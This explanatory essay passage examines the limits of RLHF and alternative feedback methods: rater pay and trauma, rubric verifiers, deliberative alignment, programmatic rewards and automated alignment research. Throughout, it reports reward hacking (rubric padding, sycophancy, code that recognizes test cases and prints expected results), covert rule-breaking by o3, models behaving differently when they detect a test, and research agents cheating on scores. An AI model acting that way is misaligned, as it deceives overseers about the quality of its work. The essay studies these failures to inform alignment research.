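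OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

Workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and some passages were well over 1,000 words. At 250 passages, a worker has about two minutes for each. Sama said the target was 70, which allows nearly eight minutes.

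All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read. The four described the counseling as rare and unhelpful, while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. Sama canceled its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. Most of the workers then moved to lower-paid projects, and some lost their jobs.

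Four interviews are too few to show how common such injuries are, and preference raters mostly read milder material. But collecting feedback on rare harms by selecting conversations about them exposes some raters to distressing material much more often. At the rate OpenAI reported, someone who reads 100 random messages a day would see one with signs of suicidal thoughts about once in 20 working days, while a rater assigned to a set of suicide-related conversations reads them all day.

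### What cheap work does to the data

Paying raters per item, which Casper and colleagues say is common, rewards them for working fast. At $1.30 per comparison, a rater who spends seven minutes on each earns about $11 an hour, while one who skims each in a minute earns $78. Skimming favors whatever is visible at a glance, such as length, formatting and a confident tone.

Hurried labeling also leaves questions unanswered. Perrigo found a record of a Sama worker asking OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if the victim's consent became ambiguous. The record contains no reply. Workers who get no answer have to guess, and their guesses may differ.

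Raters can also save time by having a chatbot do the judging. Casper and colleagues, citing research on crowdworkers, warned in 2023 that people were increasingly handing such work to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of human oversight. The developer then unknowingly pays the human price for a judgment it could have bought from a language model for a cent or two.

The damage is easy to miss because the data may look better. Suppose honest raters pick the better of two answers 75% of the time, with independent errors, and a chatbot picks it 80% of the time. If 40% of raters secretly use that chatbot, average accuracy rises from 75% to 77%, and agreement between raters rises from about 63% to 70%. But everyone who uses the chatbot makes the same mistakes. On the 20% of pairs the chatbot gets wrong, 55% of all raters now choose the worse answer, up from 25%, so a majority vote among many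 raters will usually be wrong.

Common quality checks offer little protection against raters who let a chatbot decide for them. A chatbot can easily pass an attention test, and it may give the same answer when a comparison is repeated. A developer who rejects raters for inconsistency or for disagreeing with the majority could end up keeping the ones who rely on a chatbot.

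## Which shortcomings are inherent, and what other kinds of feedback change

A developer with an unlimited budget could pay raters by the hour, stop them from using chatbots and have several careful people judge every comparison. The reward would still depend on their opinions of the answers. If this dependence alone makes some harm inevitable, developers need other kinds of feedback as well as better raters.

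### The argument that the flaw is inherent

Casper and colleagues warn that a model can exploit any gap between what is good and what people rate as good. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Training rewards an answer for the quality people judge it to have.
2. People's judgments depart from real quality in some systematic way.
3. Optimization makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever earned them the score.
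4. The trained model will therefore give some answers that people judge to be good but that do harm.

In one example, people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by rating flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, because raters couldn't tell this apart from reaching for the object.

Developers can collect more informative feedback than quick comparisons. Suppose one kind of answer is always worth 1 to a rater. Another kind is worth 10, but the rater recognizes its value only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks it worthless. In comparisons, the first kind wins 60% of the time. If the rater gives scores instead, the second kind averages 4 and comes out ahead. Casper and colleagues use this example to show that comparisons don't record how much better one answer seems than another, though they add that people find scores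 harder to give and less consistent. For some tasks, developers can avoid ratings altogether by running a program's tests or checking an answer against a known solution. But somebody still has to decide what to test, and the resulting measure of quality can be wrong. Shapira and colleagues call a bias in such a reward a specification failure, since a correct checker would have distinguished good answers from bad ones.

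The strongest objection to the claim that human judgments depart systematically from real quality is that raters can be given help. The claim leaves open how large the departure is, and if a critic model helped raters catch every serious error, the remaining departure might be too small to matter. So far, help has fallen well short of that. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. A critic model also can't detect harm that hasn't happened yet.

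The third reply is to optimize mildly, so that the model never gets far enough from the base policy to find the reward's worst mistakes. This does prevent some disasters, including overoptimization. It doesn't remove the problem, as a result from Shapira and colleagues shows. For any property of an answer and a small β,

change in the property's average ≈ β × covariance of the property with the score

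The covariance is positive if the base policy's answers with more of the property tend to score higher. Each answer's score is its real quality plus an error, the amount by which the reward overrates it. If quality and error are unrelated, training raises average quality by β times the variance of quality, and average error by β times the variance of the error. With variances of 1 and 0.25 and β at 0.1, quality rises by 0.1 and error by 0.025, so a fifth of the rise in score is error. Halving β halves both amounts, so the fraction stays the same.

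Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes. These correct the reward model where it gives high scores to answers that raters dislike, but not where the raters themselves overrate an answer.

The argument survives all three replies, but it doesn't show how many harmful answers there will be, and an overrated answer may be mediocre rather than harmful. Nor does it show that training makes a model worse overall. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 did. The theoretical results that Casper and colleagues cite have the same limit. One shows that in complex environments, almost any stand-in for the true goal can be increased at the true goal's expense, but not how often training will cause this. Casper and colleagues also cite experiments in which such failures became more likely as agents became more capable. This is more worrying, because developers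 keep training more capable models.

### Problems that better RLHF could solve

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable and fundamental ones. Developers could solve a tractable problem with better methods while still using RLHF. Such methods can also reduce a fundamental problem, but overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF, so developers should either avoid RLHF or compensate with other safety measures. They admit that the distinction isn't sharp and that several cases are marginal.

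Their list has more than 20 entries, which don't correspond one-to-one to the six weaknesses of human feedback. The table applies their reasons to those six weaknesses.

| Weakness | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bias toward agreement | Mostly tractable | Developers can select and train raters, or penalize agreement with false claims. Raters who share the user's mistake will still reward it. |
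| Short-term approval | Fundamental | A rating records approval, not benefit, even if the developer collects it months later. |
| Inconsistency | Mostly tractable | Repeated items and averaging reduce random error. Preferences that change with context don't fit a single score. |
| Disagreement | Fundamental, but not specific to RLHF | Any method that gives everyone the same model has to favor some people's values. |
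| Undetected error | Partly tractable | Developers can show raters hidden facts and allow more time. Some work will still be too hard for people to judge. |
| Cost | Fundamental | Longer conversations and more detailed feedback take more of a rater's effort. |

The row on agreement is the most debatable. Casper and colleagues discuss sycophancy both under raters' harmful biases, which they call tractable, and under people's vulnerability to being misled, which they call fundamental. Both classifications fit, because a rater who knows that muscle can't turn into fat can learn to mark down answers that contain this mistake, while a rater who believes the mistake needs a source of facts.

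A tractable problem can still be far from solved. Casper and colleagues classed the vulnerability of trained models to deliberate attack as tractable, but conceded that nobody had guaranteed robustness against realistic attacks. Three years later, Fein and colleagues still found reward models that favored a user's wrong answer in more than half of their test cases.

The categories also depend on what counts as RLHF. Training is still RLHF if a person reads a critic model's comments and then chooses an answer, but not if the critic makes the choice, even though the rest of the training may be identical.

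### A language model as the judge

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, uses a model for part of the judging. The assistant first drafts answers to harmful requests, criticizes each draft using a written principle, and revises it. The developer fine-tunes the assistant on the revisions. Next, the assistant writes pairs of answers, and a model given a principle picks the less harmful one in each pair. The developer trains a reward model on those choices, then runs reinforcement learning as usual. Anthropic still used human ratings for helpfulness.

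Training a model on feedback from another AI model is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers have also used it to train agents in text-based games and control tasks, in some cases with no human involvement. Google researchers reported in 2023 that people liked summaries from a model trained on AI feedback about as much as those from a model trained on human feedback, and estimated that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one. Summaries are short, and a reader can compare them with the original, so the result may not carry over to harder judgments.

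AI feedback makes it affordable to judge long conversations and millions of answers, and it spares people from reading the worst of them. It can also make judgments more consistent, since the same model applies the same principle every time. But if a developer uses one model for all the judgments, there are no other ratings to offset its errors.

Replacing human raters with language models does not remove the bias toward agreement. Language models judged the preference pairs for Tülu 3, and Yang and colleagues found that the preferred answers tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones. The judges had been trained on human text and, in many cases, on human ratings. Model judges can also be too generous in other ways. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which asks models whether machine learning research proposals are methodologically sound, found a persistent bias toward optimism.

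Written principles are much easier to object to than the unstated preferences of several dozen contractors, because anyone can read them. Disagreements about values then become disagreements about what the principles should say, and the developer usually settles these alone.

### Scoring against a rubric

A principle such as "choose the more helpful answer" leaves a judge a lot of room. A rubric is narrower, because it lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain and gives each item a weight. A model called the verifier marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is

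reward = (weights of the desired items met + weights of the undesired items avoided) / sum of all weights

A rubric for a question about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure medicine might give 5 points for mentioning the risk to the kidneys, 3 for suggesting the person ask a pharmacist, and 4 for not recommending a dose without knowing which medicine the person takes. An answer that mentions the kidney risk, leaves out the pharmacist and recommends no dose earns 9 out of 12, or 0.75. If the verifier wrongly credits it with suggesting a pharmacist, it earns 1. An answer that met every item but added a false claim about another drug would also earn 1.

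Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both kinds of failure at Scale AI. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies served as a reference panel. At regular checkpoints the team looked at the items for which the model had just begun to get credit, and computed

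exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

| Verifier and subject | Agreement with the panel | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

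By the end of training with the weak verifier, the model was mostly learning to get credit it hadn't earned. The panel's score rose much less than the verifier's and then leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model lost a quarter of its gain after step 200, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving. Larger Qwen models showed the same pattern with the weak verifier.

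The verifiers' most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was to credit an item that asked for two things when the answer contained only one. They also accepted claims that the answer only implied, or gave credit for being on the right topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that requires no panel. They show the trained model the rubric, collect its answers, and compare how likely it is to write them with and without the rubric. The two probabilities should move closer together as the model learns. In all four runs, this measure tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. A developer could use the measure to decide when to stop training. It couldn't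 reveal a bad rubric, though, because a model that had learned a bad rubric thoroughly would also get a good result.

Even with the stronger verifier, frontier judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while frontier judges that compared whole answers without it preferred the model from before this training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubric items mostly checked for the presence of something in an answer, and every item in the data had a positive weight, so the model could earn points by adding claims and lost none for adding false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as correlational. All of the judges were also language models, and the panel agreed with human graders only about as well as human graders agreed with one another.

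Some proposed repairs make it harder for a model to get undeserved credit for a rubric item. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some items at each training step, so the model can't rely on exploiting the same few. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) checks items with a program wherever possible. For each remaining item, it shows the verifier only the evidence needed to judge it. Neither method adds items that the rubric's writers forgot.

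Rubrics suit questions with several known requirements, especially in fields where an ordinary rater would miss an omission. An expert writes the requirements once, and the verifier can apply them to thousands of answers. The developer must also decide openly how much weight to give safety relative to completeness. But the verifier can reintroduce agreement bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, wordiness and self-praise (telling the judge how good the answer is) among the typical ways models exploit rubrics.

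### Training on a written policy

Constitutional AI and rubrics use text to score answers. A developer can also teach the text to the model itself. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, starts by giving a model the company's safety policy to reason about before answering. A judge with access to the policy selects good examples, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them without the policy in the prompt, so the model has to recall the rules. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, with the judge supplying the reward.

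The clearest evidence comes from a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, taught OpenAI's o3 model a policy against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information from users. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model behaved better when it identified a situation as a test, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

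Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's written policy for its models, asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being observed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares that request with the company's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an investigator using interpretability tools found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior, or by how much. The 43% figure is a reason to doubt that Claude follows this request reliably, but it doesn't show that Claude behaves badly when it thinks nobody is watching.

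A policy can cover delayed harm, which ratings miss. For example, it can forbid a model to encourage people to stop taking prescribed medicine, even if they would be grateful for the encouragement. It doesn't require comparing two answers or relying on a rater who may share the user's mistake. But a model can learn a bad rule as faithfully as a good one. If Meta had trained its chatbots to follow the standards that permitted romantic conversations with children, more effective training would have made the chatbots more harmful. Policy writers also have to anticipate problems, and OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time before April 2025 without adding a test for it.

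### Rewards checked by a program

In math and programming, a program can replace both the rater and the judge, giving a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Once someone has written the tests, each additional check takes almost no extra work. The program's scores are consistent, and they aren't affected by fatigue or by whether the answer flatters anyone.

Programmatic rewards can still reward the wrong thing. Suppose a model solves a programming problem properly in 20% of its attempts, and in another 1% writes code that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results. Both kinds of program get a reward of 1, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Once nearly every attempt passes, about 5% of the programs are fakes. If the model solved a harder problem properly in only 0.1% of attempts and still faked 1%, about 91% of the passing programs would be fakes.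 Programmatic rewards are therefore least reliable on problems the model can barely solve, unless the tests are good enough to catch the fakes.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking* contrasts this kind of explicit rule-gaming, the typical failure of program-checked rewards, with the flattery and padding that rubrics tend to produce. Rule-gaming may be easier to find, since a developer can hold back some of the tests or read the code. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that reinforcement learning on checkable math problems also makes models more overconfident. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research in which models improved substantially even when the reward was spurious, so a better test score doesn't prove that the reward was sound.

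The greater limitation is that no program can detect most of the harms in personal advice. No test can determine whether someone should apologize to their sister. A developer who uses programs to check math and code has to evaluate the rest another way, usually with human ratings, a rubric or a language model.

### What AI researchers can fix when there is a score

Developers may not need human preferences to reduce a failure they can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and overconfident answers. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again, for up to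 48 hours.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents had three to five benchmarks for each failure, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, math or following instructions. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never seen and in larger models. When the agents had only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

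For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

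The agents reduced sycophancy but didn't eliminate it. In two runs, they closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. The benchmarks covered only factual sycophancy, not whether a model flatters people about their conduct or whether its advice leaves them better off. In another sycophancy run, the researchers accepted only unusually novel methods. The winning method did at least as well on the benchmarks but worse in a separate test with open-ended conversations.

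The agents also tried to exploit the score. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier result. None of these attempts became a reported method, though Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. By contrast, Llama 2's developers used more than a million human comparisons. The two figures aren't equivalent, because those comparisons shaped the whole assistant, while the 2,400 examples targeted ten failures that the audit could measure. The agents work by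 improving a measured score, so they can't target failures that nobody has thought to measure.

### What AI judges miss when there isn't one

Some judgments have no benchmark, so a developer has to ask whether a model's opinion can replace an expert's. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

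In 60% of pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal that the experts preferred, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.20 for the model and an estimated 0.54 for the human, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck.

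Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. General ability evidently doesn't guarantee agreement with experts on questions like these.

The human figure is also uncertain. Discussion and confidence filtering raised agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%, and keeping only the pairs with a wide gap in scores raised it to 77%. This filtering removed most of the pairs that experts found hard to separate. In a comment on the LessWrong post about *TASTE*, a reader objects that the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Both might have done better with more effort.

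Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures whether a model agrees with the experts, not whether the experts were right. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them.
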